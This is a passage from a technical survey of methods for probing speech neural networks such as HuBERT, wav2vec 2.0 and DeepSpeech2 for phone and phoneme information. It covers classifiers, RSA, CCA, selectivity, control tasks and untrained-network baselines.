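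For words, by contrast, silhouette scores were similar after PCA and LDA, so word identity seems to be among the larger differences between the vectors. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) uses the same comparison to distinguish decodable information from salient information.

LDA needs held-out data as much as a classifier does. The Dutch word test fitted the projection to about 300 recordings of 50 words. In a space of 768 dimensions, some projection can almost always separate 300 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so only a high score on the remaining recordings is evidence that the layer distinguishes the words.

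### Single neurons or whole layers

The methods so far take a layer's vector as a whole. Each of its numbers is the output of one neuron, and a researcher may want to know whether individual neurons respond to particular phones. For phones $i$ and $j$, the d-prime of a neuron is the gap between its mean activations in units of their typical spread:

$$d'_{ij}=\frac{|\mu_i-\mu_j|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}}$$

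Khorrami and Räsänen scored each layer by taking the root mean square of d-prime over all its neurons and averaging over all pairs of phones. In their three networks, single neurons separated phones, syllables and words poorly. The acoustic input scored highest or nearly highest, so its individual frequency channels were about as informative as any hidden layer's neurons. But classifiers did far better with a whole hidden layer than with the input.

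These results are compatible, because many weak signals can add up. If a neuron has a d-prime of 0.2 and normally distributed activations, the best possible threshold separates two equally common phones with 54 percent accuracy. If 512 such neurons varied independently, their combined d-prime would be $0.2\sqrt{512}\approx4.5$, enough for about 99 percent. Real neurons carry overlapping information, so the gain is smaller. Averaging can also hide a specialised neuron. One neuron with a d-prime of 5 among 511 with a d-prime of zero gives a root mean square of only 0.22, so a search for specialised neurons should report the highest values as well as the average.

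Another approach starts from a trained linear probe. Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, ranked neurons by the size of their weights $\theta$, after adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda_1\sum_n|\theta_n|+\lambda_2\sum_n\theta_n^2$$

Chowdhury and colleagues trained their probe with two regularization terms, one that pushes many weights to zero and one that spreads weight over neurons that carry similar information. They then retrained the probe on growing shares of the top-ranked neurons until its accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy with the full network. For a speaker's gender, roughly 1 to 5 percent of the neurons were enough, but small sets from other parts of the network also worked. A minimal set found this way is therefore enough for the probe, but it is not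 the only place that holds the information. They did not test phones.

A whole-layer probe is the better first choice for testing whether a layer encodes phones. Single-neuron measures help with narrower questions, such as which neurons to switch off in a later experiment.

### Comparing activations with a reference

Phones can be more or less alike, and a classifier that treats every error equally ignores this. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the gradations. It takes pairs of items and correlates the similarity of their activations with their similarity in a reference description:

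$$\text{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j),\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j)\big)$$

In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) measured the similarity of two transcriptions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one phoneme string into the other, dividing by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1. *Peak* and *speak* differ by one insertion, and the longer word has four phonemes, so their similarity is 0.75.

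RSA works less well if the reference records only whether two frames have the same phoneme. With 39 equally common phonemes, only about one pair in 39 matches. If the matching pairs are more similar than the others by one within-group standard deviation, the correlation is only about 0.16. The same gap would give 0.45 if half the pairs matched. Chrupała and colleagues suspect that this kind of imbalance contributed to the low RSA scores they found for single frames.

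The choice of reference can also change the result. Khorrami and Räsänen note that a reference for phones could reflect articulation, permitted sound sequences or listeners' judgements. They preferred other measures for plain categories. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used RSA where the reference was continuous: MFCCs for acoustics and text-based word vectors for meaning.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions in which the activations $X$ and the reference $Y$ agree. The first pair of directions gives

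$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(a^\top X,\ b^\top Y)$$

and each later pair maximises the same correlation while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The overall score is the mean of the correlations $\rho_i$, or a weighted mean, $\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i$, that favours directions accounting for more of the original data. The weighted version is projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA).

CCA can use phone labels coded as vectors of 39 numbers, with a 1 for the correct phone and 0 elsewhere. It then finds the same directions in the activations as LDA does. One easy distinction, such as hissing sounds against all others, can make the first correlation high in every layer, so that correlation alone is not a useful score for such labels. CCA suits comparisons with either labels or continuous references, but because it fits directions to the data, it can pick up chance correlations in small samples.

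Mutual information measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. The activations need discrete labels for this, so the researcher first clusters them and then counts how often each cluster $c$ occurs with each phone $y$:

$$I(C;Y)=\sum_{c,y}p(c,y)\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

Dividing by the entropy of the phone labels puts the result between 0 and 1. Unlike the purity score above, this measure lets a phone have many clusters, so it can capture a phone that sounds different in different contexts. But the number of clusters affects the score. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* used 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words. Its word test had about 6,900 examples, fewer than two per cluster on average, and a cluster with a single test example counts as perfectly informative. Such scores can be used to rank layers, but their absolute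 values provide little information.

### How large a probe should be

Larger probes can detect information that linear probes miss. Suppose a layer has two informative neurons. The first is positive before /i/ and negative before /u/. The second is positive for /b/ before /i/ and for /p/ before /u/, and negative for the other two combinations. The consonant is /b/ when the neurons' signs agree and /p/ when they differ. A small MLP can use this rule, but a linear probe cannot, because no straight line separates the two consonants.

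Something similar may happen in real networks. Khorrami and Räsänen found that nearest neighbours classified phones clearly better than a linear SVM did in all three of their networks, while the two differed little for syllables and words. They conclude that the networks encode phones in a way that depends on context. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two classifiers differ in more than the shape of their boundaries.

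*Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) found that the ranking of popular speech models depends heavily on the probe placed on top of them, and it recommends larger probes in various scenarios. However, it aimed to help people choose a model for an application, where they will train a further network anyway. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether good performance comes from the speech model or the added network.

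The choice of probe matters a great deal. If the activations preserve all the information in the audio, a large enough probe with enough data can learn to recognise phones by itself. In the extreme case, the probe is a speech recogniser and would succeed on the raw waveform.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger in ELMo, a network trained on text. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, then trained the same probes on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random part of speech. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. An MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so it was much better at memorising but barely better at the real task.

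Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it can rank layers differently from accuracy. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and left its accuracy at 97.2. The usual remedy, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

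*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74 percent on random parts of speech, which made it appear the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The control task assumes that activations cannot help predict random labels, so any accuracy must come from the probe, but activations do help if they make words easy to identify.

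It is best to report results for both a linear probe and a small MLP trained on the same data, and to compare their scores across layers. If both scores rise and peak in the same layers, the conclusion does not depend on the size of the probe. If the MLP scores much higher in early layers and the linear probe catches up later, the network is probably making the phones easier to read in deeper layers. If the MLP is ahead in only a few layers, those layers may store the phones non-linearly or the MLP may be doing extra computation, and further controls are needed to tell which.

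A larger probe does not always score higher, either. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes at 19 layers of audio language models, on properties such as tone of voice. The MLP's accuracy ranged from 4.1 percentage points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it, and was one point lower on average. The paper takes this as a sign that the linear probe was close to the limit of what was decodable. But an MLP that scores four points lower has probably fitted noise in its training data, so a better probe or more data might have found more.

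### Scores for unequal classes

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. If one phone is much more common than the others, accuracy mostly reflects that phone. Unweighted average recall (UAR) gives every class the same influence. A class's recall $R_c$ is the share of its examples that the probe finds, and UAR is the mean over classes:

$$\text{UAR}=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}R_c$$

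Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account. The precision $P_c$ of a class is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct:

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

*Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) probed text models for the initial consonants, finals and tones of 2,300 characters, and used macro-F1 because it weights all classes equally.

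Relative error reduction (RER) compares accuracy with that of a probe that always predicts the most common class:

$$\text{RER}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}}$$

Suppose a test set has 900 examples of /t/ and 100 of /g/. The results below, for three layers, are invented.

| Layer | Recall for /t/ | Recall for /g/ | Accuracy | RER | UAR | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
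| A | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 22% | 69.0% | 0.73 |
| B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | −5% | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| C | 80% | 95% | 81.5% | −85% | 87.5% | 0.70 |

Layer A has the highest accuracy, although its probe misses most of the /g/s. Layers B and C tie on unweighted average recall (UAR), at 87.5 percent. Layer C has the lowest macro-F1 because its probe labels 180 /t/s as /g/, nearly twice the number of real /g/s.

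On a single test set, RER ranks layers in the same order as accuracy, because the most common class's share of the data is the same for every layer. RER is more useful for comparing tasks. An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to an RER of 79 percent with 37 equally common phones, but only 9 percent on a boundary test where 78 percent of frames have no boundary. Boundary tests usually need separate scores that allow for small timing errors.

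The choice of score does not always change the result. Khorrami and Räsänen found UAR and overall accuracy highly correlated and reported only UAR. A researcher can easily check whether the choice matters by computing both, along with the recall for each phone. The training should also match the score. A probe trained without class weights favours common phones, so a low UAR may reflect the training more than the layer.

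### Seven tools on six speech models

Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, compared many of these tools on the same activations from the smaller and larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. Data2vec is a self-supervised model that learns to predict the activations of a slowly updated copy of itself. The comparison covered phone identity (39 phones), word identity (500 words) and word meaning (reference vectors for 4,000 words).

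For all three properties, Pasad used several versions of CCA and two further measures of similarity. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors, after centring each number on its mean:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible. Mutual information and linear classification need discrete labels, so Pasad applied them only to phones and words.

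The tools often produced similar curves. For word identity in the smaller wav2vec 2.0, they all ranked the layers similarly. For meaning in the larger HuBERT, all except Procrustes distance followed the same trend. The versions of CCA gave similar results throughout, except the one that used only the first correlation, which failed on phones and words. Drawing different samples of the data changed the results little.

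The methods differed most clearly on phones in the smaller data2vec. CCA and the linear classifier produced curves with two peaks, whereas mutual information, CKA and Procrustes distance peaked at layer 4 and then fell steadily. Pasad attributes such differences to what each method optimises. The grouping also fits the Dutch results. CCA and linear classifiers can find phone information in directions with little variance, while clusters and whole-space comparisons mostly reflect the directions with the most variance. If that explanation is right, data2vec's later layers still encode phones, but in directions with less variance.

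The linear classifier also kept high scores over more layers than the other tools, especially in data2vec, which made it less useful for telling good layers apart. CKA had the opposite problem of low scores, which never exceeded 0.4 for phones and words or 0.2 for meaning. Procrustes distance failed on meaning, with scores near zero in every layer and some distances above the theoretical maximum. Adding clusters pushed mutual information towards 1 without changing the shape of the curves much.

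Pasad then trained networks on top of single layers for phone recognition, speech recognition and two tasks that involve understanding a request. PWCCA and linear classification predicted the results better than CKA and mutual information did. Across models, layers with equally high linear accuracy could perform quite differently, and PWCCA separated them more gradually. A PWCCA run for word identity took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 85 for the linear classifier and 129 for mutual information.

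Pasad recommends PWCCA as the most reliable of these tools, and the evidence supports this for choosing a layer to build on. But the test used only one kind of added network per task, and the 2023 benchmarking study found that such choices can change rankings. PWCCA scores for phones also predicted phone and speech recognition less well than scores for words did, mainly because of data2vec. A PWCCA score of 0.6 can't be converted into a number of correctly identified phones. A classifier tested on held-out speakers shows more directly whether /b/ and /p/ can be decoded.

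## Baselines and controls for a probe score

A probe may label 70 percent of held-out phones correctly because of something the network learned in training. It could also reach that score because some phones are more common than others, because the audio already distinguishes many of them, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorize. To separate these explanations, a researcher reruns the probe with one thing changed, such as the labels, the input features or the network's weights, and compares the scores.

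### The most frequent class

The simplest baseline gives every example the most common label in the training data. It uses no activations, so a probe that scores higher has found some information in its input about the labels.

The probe and its baseline need to be scored with the same metric. When Rahul and colleagues probed Gemma for 57 phone classes, always guessing the most common phone gave a macro-F1 of only 0.003, because a constant answer scores zero on the other 56 classes. That average implies an F1 of about 0.17 on the most common phone, which means the phone fills roughly 9 percent of the frames, so always guessing it would give an accuracy of about 9 percent.

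A baseline is harder to beat when its guesses use more information. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) compares word probes with two such baselines. Picking the most common word of the right length succeeds for 14.9 percent of words of length 3 but only 0.4 percent of words of length 4. Picking the most common word for a given triphone, a sequence of three phonemes, succeeds 50.3 percent of the time. For a word probe, 50 percent accuracy may therefore require no more than information about three neighbouring phonemes. The best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 exceeded 90 percent, well above both baselines. The equivalent for phones is to guess the most common phone given its neighbours, which shows how much a probe could gain from context alone.

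### Acoustic features

Running the probe on MFCCs or log-Mel energies tests whether the network adds anything to a fixed description of the sound. The result depends on how much information that description includes. The visually grounded network of Alishahi and colleagues receives 13 MFCCs per frame, and its recurrent layers output 512 numbers. For 39 phones, a linear probe has 546 parameters on the MFCCs and 20,007 on a recurrent layer. Unlike a single MFCC frame, the recurrent layer also carries information from earlier frames. A fairer baseline joins the features of several neighbouring frames into one vector and adds an MLP probe, in case only curved boundaries can separate the phones.

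The raw waveform is an especially weak baseline for a linear probe. Gemma's embedding layer is only a linear transformation of 40 milliseconds of audio, and Rahul and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.04 for phones there, compared with 0.646 at layer 11. A linear probe also failed to predict pitch from the embedding layer ($R^2=-0.02$), but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 by layer 4. Although the waveform contains the pitch, a weighted sum of its samples cannot recover it, because a 40-millisecond piece can begin at any point in the voice's cycle. Some of the rise in the phone score may likewise come from processing that a standard log-Mel formula would also do, and a log-Mel baseline would show how much.

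### The same network untrained

An untrained copy of the network has the same layers, number of neurons and access to neighbouring frames. If a probe scores higher on the trained network, the difference comes from training.

Random weights can raise a probe's score considerably. A random layer combines its inputs into many new numbers and passes them through a nonlinear function, so a linear probe on its output can draw boundaries that would be curved in the original features. Engineers have used this for decades in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network random and train only a simple model on its output. In the aspiration test of Martin and colleagues, which uses words like *peak*, *speak* and *beak*, the random HuBERT scored above chance on both the phone and the phoneme contrast, though below the trained networks.

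Tanibata and colleagues saved copies of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 after 100 training updates, when the networks were still close to untrained. These copies scored an F1 between 0.65 and 0.68 on phone boundaries, but only about 0.18 on phoneme identity. The fully trained HuBERT scored 0.76 on both. Training therefore accounts for most of HuBERT's phoneme score but only about 0.1 points of its boundary score, a difference the final scores alone don't reveal.

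Initial weights vary with the random seed, so probing one untrained copy of the model gives only one of a range of possible scores. Probing several copies takes little compute because none of them needs training.

### A network trained on other sounds

Training on any audio could teach a network useful general skills, such as filtering out noise or detecting sudden changes. Researchers therefore compare a network trained on speech with one trained on non-speech audio to find out what learning from speech adds.

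Martin and colleagues compared a HuBERT trained on speech with one trained on non-speech audio from AudioSet, a large collection of sound clips. With the full vectors, both scored almost perfectly on the aspiration test, so the test could not show whether training on speech had helped. Martin and colleagues then reduced each network's vectors to a few principal components, choosing the number with two kinds of control test. A probe should pass the positive controls, such as telling consonants from vowels, and fail the negative controls, such as telling whether the sound four positions earlier was a consonant or a vowel. They used 16 components each for the speech-trained network and a random network, and 8 for the non-speech network. The speech-trained HuBERT now did better than the other two, but the non-speech network had half as many components, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

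A non-speech baseline is only informative if its training worked. For their Dutch checkpoint study, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of acoustic scenes. Other researchers had already shown that this model could learn to classify environmental sounds. The amount of audio was also close to the 831 hours of Dutch used to train the speech models.

### Randomized labels

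Another control keeps the activations but shuffles the labels among the examples. Rahul and colleagues did this and retrained the probe at every layer. For phones, the shuffled score was about 0.016, so the final layer's 0.08 is low but still above the baseline. Some shuffled controls for pitch and energy scored far below zero in deeper layers. Rahul and colleagues took this as a sign of numerical instability and gave little weight to isolated results in those layers.

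Shuffling the labels shows what score to expect when they are unrelated to the layer's activations. It can't show whether a probe memorizes, because memorizing shuffled training labels doesn't help on new examples. It also misses leakage between adjacent frames, because each frame gets its own random label.

The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, in which every word keeps one random part of speech, do reward memorization. The random labels have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. As a formula, selectivity is

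$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A control task has a ceiling. If a share $c$ of the test words also occurs in the training data, and guessing is right with probability $q$ for the rest, the highest accuracy to expect is

$$c+(1-c)\,q$$

With $c=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the ceiling is 91 percent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters reaches this ceiling by returning the label of each known word and the most common label for unknown ones. The paper also objects that *love* can be a noun or a verb in the real task but has only one label in the control, which makes the control unlike natural language. Selectivity is therefore best understood as a check for one shortcut, recognizing the word and recalling its label.

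Measuring selectivity can change the conclusion drawn from an untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word vectors. A linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.6 percent on the trained layer and 96.3 percent on the untrained network, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network, while the trained layer offered other evidence about parts of speech. They also cite a 2018 study in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had less training data, which gave it less opportunity to memorize.

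*Probing via Prompting* ran both labelings on both versions of GPT-2, a language model for text. These are the accuracies of its linear probe, in percent:

| Network | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Untrained | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

On the untrained network, the probe scored hardly better with real labels than with random ones, so recognizing words could account for nearly all of its success. The score on random labels was also 13 points lower on the untrained network than on the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so researchers comparing networks should compute it separately for each.

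### Control tasks for continuous audio

Because no two frames of speech are identical, the researcher has to decide which stretches of audio should share a random label. Text is simpler because every occurrence of *cat* is the same string of letters.

Chowdhury and colleagues gave each utterance its own random label in the control task. The test utterances were new, so nothing the probe had memorized could help with them. The high selectivity therefore cannot be evidence against memorization, although Chowdhury and colleagues took it as such. Subtracting the reported selectivity from the accuracy gives the control score. In one network's test of seven languages, accuracy was 86.0 percent and selectivity 75.7, so the control score was 10.3 percent, below the 15.0 percent achieved by always guessing the same label. For speaker gender, the control scores of the four networks ranged from 26 to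 55 percent, when a choice between two labels should give about 50. Selectivity here is roughly accuracy minus chance, and it exaggerates the probe's success where the control fell below chance.

Giving each phone a random label does not work either. If every /p/ becomes /m/ and every /b/ becomes /s/, this only renames the categories, and the probe will do as well as before. The random labels have to be assigned to repeated items that are narrower than the property under test.

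For a phone probe, a close equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's design assigns a random, fixed phone label to each position in each word. The third sound of *speak* might always be labeled /m/, and the first sound of *beak* /a/. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing the word and the position within it. It can do this with feature slicing because frames from the middle of a sentence carry information about the surrounding sounds. A high control score would suggest that the real phone score may depend partly on recognizing familiar words.

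Without a transcript, a researcher can sort frames into a few hundred clusters by their acoustic features and give each cluster a random phone label. The probe could then have memorized the label for a new frame if it saw other frames from the same cluster in training. The same acoustic clusters should be used for every layer, so that the control is the same for all of them.

Both designs require the test data to repeat items from the training data. If no word appears in both sets, the word-based control drops to chance, but the probe can no longer use memorized words either. Holding out words is the more direct solution, but a control task is more useful when the corpus is too small for that.

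### Three networks, trained and untrained

Chrupała and colleagues examined how much an untrained baseline matters and whether this depends on the method of analysis. The main earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks, including those from 2017, had not reported phoneme scores for untrained networks.

They chose three networks:

- A transformer speech recognizer with 12 encoder layers, trained on LibriSpeech. It got 2.6 percent of words wrong on clean test recordings.
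- A visually grounded network with one convolutional and four recurrent layers, trained on spoken captions for about 8,000 photographs.
- A recurrent speech recognizer trained on the same captions, with nearly the same encoder as the visually grounded network. Its error rate was 24.4 percent, because Chrupała and colleagues designed it for comparison more than for performance.

For each network, they also probed a version with random weights. They applied classifiers and RSA, first to single frames and then to whole utterances:

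| | Single frames | Whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Predict the phoneme at this frame | Predict which phonemes occur in the utterance |
| RSA | Correlate the similarity of two frames with whether they share a phoneme | Correlate the similarity of two utterances with the similarity of their phoneme strings |

Each utterance was reduced to one vector, either by averaging all its frames or by learning a weighted average. The learned weights gave more erratic results. In the frame-level representational similarity analysis (RSA), each frame appeared in only one pair so that the pairs were independent.

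For the transformer, every method except frame-level RSA showed a large gap between the trained and random versions. Frame-level RSA gave low correlations for both. Phonemes were easiest to decode shortly before the final layer.

The frame-level classifier scored almost the same on the trained and random versions of the two recurrent networks. The utterance-level methods showed a clear gap between them, which appeared in the first recurrent layers and widened in later layers. A researcher who used only the frame-level classifier would have concluded that training had little effect on how these networks encode phonemes.

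Similar captions tend to describe similar pictures, so the visually grounded network might appear to encode phoneme strings when it only encodes what the pictures show. To test this, Chrupała and colleagues measured how much better they could predict the similarity of phoneme strings when they added the similarity of activations, $X$, to the similarity of the images, $Z$:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}}=\frac{e_Z-e_{X+Z}}{e_Z}$$

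Here $e$ is the squared error of a linear regression. Activations from the upper recurrent layers improved the prediction substantially, so the images alone could not explain the result.

### Why random recurrent layers help

In simplified form, a recurrent layer $i$ computes its output at time $t$ as

$$h_t^{(i)}=\phi\big(W h_t^{(i-1)}+U h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. Even if $W$ and $U$ are random, $W$ recombines the features of the current frame and $U$ adds information from the frames just before it. Both help a linear probe, because the sounds next to a phone are evidence about the phone itself. Each further layer repeats the process, and in the random recurrent networks the frame-level phoneme score rose with depth.

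Transformer layers do not favour neighbouring frames in this way. Even the first layer mixes all frames of the recording, and with random weights the mixture does not depend on which frames are relevant. Chrupała and colleagues argue that this makes the activations close to random, and they found that the phoneme score stayed flat across layers. Meng, Goldwater and Tang later found that an untrained transformer depends on only a narrow stretch of audio, which suggests a slightly different explanation. Transformer layers add their output to their input, so each frame's own information may pass through the layers largely unchanged, with nothing useful added.

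The utterance-level gap is real, but its size doesn't directly measure how much the trained network learned about phonemes. In the random recurrent networks, averaging over time leaves vectors close to zero, which Chrupała and colleagues say makes them uninformative. The frame-level scores show that these networks do carry phoneme information, so part of the gap arises because averaging removes that information.

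Chrupała and colleagues recommend always running the analysis on randomly initialized networks as a baseline. They also advise against relying on a single method, even one as common as the frame-level classifier, and suggest utterance-level methods as a complement to frame-level ones.

### One score, several claims

In the 2017 study of grounded speech by Alishahi and colleagues, how much a recurrent layer appears to add depends on the baseline. They trained a logistic probe on phonemes from 5,000 synthetic utterances. Always guessing the most common phoneme gave an accuracy of 11 percent. Their plot shows an accuracy of about 50 percent for the MFCCs and about 77.5 percent for the best recurrent layer. That layer's gain is therefore about 66.5 percentage points over the majority guess, but about 27.5 over the MFCCs.

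Relative error reduction works with any baseline. If the baseline's error is $e_0$ and the probe's is $e$, the reduction is $(e_0-e)/e_0$:

| Probe input | Baseline | Calculation | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | Most common phoneme | (0.89 − 0.50) / 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Best layer | Most common phoneme | (0.89 − 0.225) / 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Best layer | MFCCs | (0.50 − 0.225) / 0.50 | 0.55 |

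The 0.75 supports the claim that phonemes are decodable from the layer. It does not show that the network contributed anything, since the same probe scores 0.44 on the acoustic features the network receives as input. The 0.55 supports the stronger claim that a linear probe can identify phonemes much better after the network has processed the audio.

Crediting training with that improvement requires the untrained network's score. If its accuracy were 70 percent (an invented figure), training would have reduced the error from 30 to 22.5 percent, a relative reduction of 0.25. If it did no better than the MFCCs, the full 0.55 would be due to training. The 2020 comparison makes the lower figure a serious possibility, because this network is also recurrent and the probe used short audio segments, each covering a single phoneme.

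## Testing for phonemes

The simplest phoneme test is frame classification, in which a probe uses a single frame's activation to predict the sound spoken at that moment. In 2017, Belinkov and Glass ran this test on two speech recognizers trained on LibriSpeech. The first, DeepSpeech2, has two convolutional and seven recurrent layers and gets 12 percent of words wrong on clean test recordings. The second, a lighter version, has five recurrent layers and gets 15 percent wrong. For each layer, Belinkov and Glass trained an MLP with 500 hidden neurons to choose among 60 phone labels from TIMIT.

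Always guessing the most common phone, [s], would be right for 7.25 percent of frames. The best recurrent layer of DeepSpeech2, the fifth of seven, reached 33.67 percent accuracy, and the best in the lighter network, the third of five, reached 37.77 percent. In both networks, accuracy rose from the input to the first convolutional layer, fell sharply at the second, climbed through the first recurrent layers and fell again near the top.

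The lower frame rate causes part of the sharp fall. Each convolutional layer skips every other time step, so frames are 10 milliseconds apart at the input but 40 milliseconds apart after the second layer. This also leaves the probe with 234,000 training frames instead of 988,000. When Belinkov and Glass ran the same trained layers without skipping, the fall was smaller but still large.

Phones were mostly no easier to decode from DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers than from its input spectrogram. Most classes of sound were harder to decode from the fifth recurrent layer than from the spectrogram. The clearest exception was affricates, such as the first sound of *chin*. An affricate starts as a stop and ends as a fricative, so information from neighbouring frames may help a probe recognize it.

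A recognizer has to output letters, so phoneme information might give way to spelling near the top. Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this idea in two languages. For English they used the lighter DeepSpeech2, and for Arabic they trained the same architecture on 700 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts. Forced alignment gave them a phoneme and a letter for every frame. Letters were slightly easier to decode than phonemes. Accuracy for both dropped between the last two recurrent layers, by these relative amounts:

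| Test recordings | Phonemes | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| English lectures | 6.36% | 5.05% |
| English audiobooks | 5.49% | 4.35% |
| Arabic broadcasts | 12.94% | 10.60% |

The drop was smaller for letters than for phonemes, as the idea predicts, but only slightly, so spelling explains only a small part of the drop.

Belinkov and colleagues also shifted the labels, so the probe had to predict a phoneme up to three places before or after the current one. Accuracy fell only moderately for earlier phonemes but quickly for later ones. The researchers attribute the difference to recurrent layers that process the audio only forwards. A frame's activation thus held information about several phonemes the speaker had already finished.

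### Newer networks and their errors

These are early results on an older kind of network, and self-supervised models score much higher. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* trained linear probes on single frames of LibriSpeech, with 39 phonemes and three labels for silence and noise. The most common phoneme label accounts for 11.6 percent of frames. The accuracies, in percent, were:

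| Network | Convolutional output | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 46 | 70 | 82 | 86 | 87 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 51 | 72 | 83 | 85 | 74 |

The gap between DeepSpeech2's 34 percent and HuBERT's 87 percent overstates the progress, because the two results use different labels. TIMIT's 60 labels distinguish sounds that the LibriSpeech labels merge, and they record what annotators heard. The LibriSpeech labels come from a dictionary, so a probe can sometimes guess them from the surrounding word. But another difference between the networks does not depend on the labels. HuBERT's transformer layers raised accuracy by up to 41 points over its convolutional output, whereas DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers gained little or nothing over the spectrogram.

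An overall score also hides differences between sounds. Tanibata and colleagues broke down the F1 of their fully trained HuBERT at layer 9:

| Class | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nasals | 0.82 |
| Fricatives | 0.81 |
| Affricates | 0.78 |
| Vowels | 0.75 |
| Approximants, such as [w] | 0.75 |
| Plosives, such as [b] and [p] | 0.71 |

Plosives may have scored low partly because of the labels. The 39-label set counts closures as silence, which this probe excluded, so it received only the burst of each plosive. A burst may last no more than a frame or two.

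Which sounds are hardest to classify varies between networks. In the 2019 recognizers, affricates were harder to classify than vowels or stops, while in HuBERT they score above both. Within one architecture, however, English and Arabic behaved alike. Belinkov and colleagues correlated the two languages' layer-by-layer scores and found correlations of 0.98 for consonants made with the lips and 0.91 for stops, but only 0.16 for sounds made in the glottis, of which Arabic has two and the English phoneme set one. Each correlation is calculated from a handful of layers, so small differences between them mean little.

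Another way to study errors is to predict articulatory features, the properties that phones share. *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings* (English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen) trained separate MLPs to detect voicing, nasality and frication in the embeddings of a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for speech recognition. Voicing and nasality were easiest to detect at layer 8, and frication at layer 6.

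No sound in the test language is both a nasal and a fricative, so if a frame receives both labels, at least one of them is wrong. Frames received both labels in 467 of 1,680 test recordings, but only 12 times at layer 9. Most of those 12 were where a nasal and a fricative were close together, so the probes may have detected two real sounds, one of them from a neighbouring stretch of audio.

### One phone, two phonemes

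For most sounds, the phone and the phoneme receive equivalent labels. A high score on all of them therefore cannot show whether a layer groups sounds by phoneme or only registers their acoustics. Martin and colleagues built their aspiration test on a case where the two groupings disagree:

| Word | Usual pronunciation of the stop | Phonemic group | Phonetic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *peak* | [pʰ] | /p/ | Aspirated |
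| *speak* | [p] | /p/ | Unaspirated |
| *beak* | [p] | /b/ | Unaspirated |

The researchers trained one linear probe on the phonemic groups and another on the phonetic groups. They repeated this for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, then averaged the results. The recordings came from a database of 26,793 words and 9,592 invented words. For each stop, the probes received the average of its frames.

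The phonemic probe could put a stop in the /p/ group just because it was aspirated or followed an [s]. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third class of sounds that also occur between [s] and a vowel, as the m of *smoke* does. Both probes had to separate all three classes, so a preceding [s] was no longer enough to place a sound in the /p/ group.

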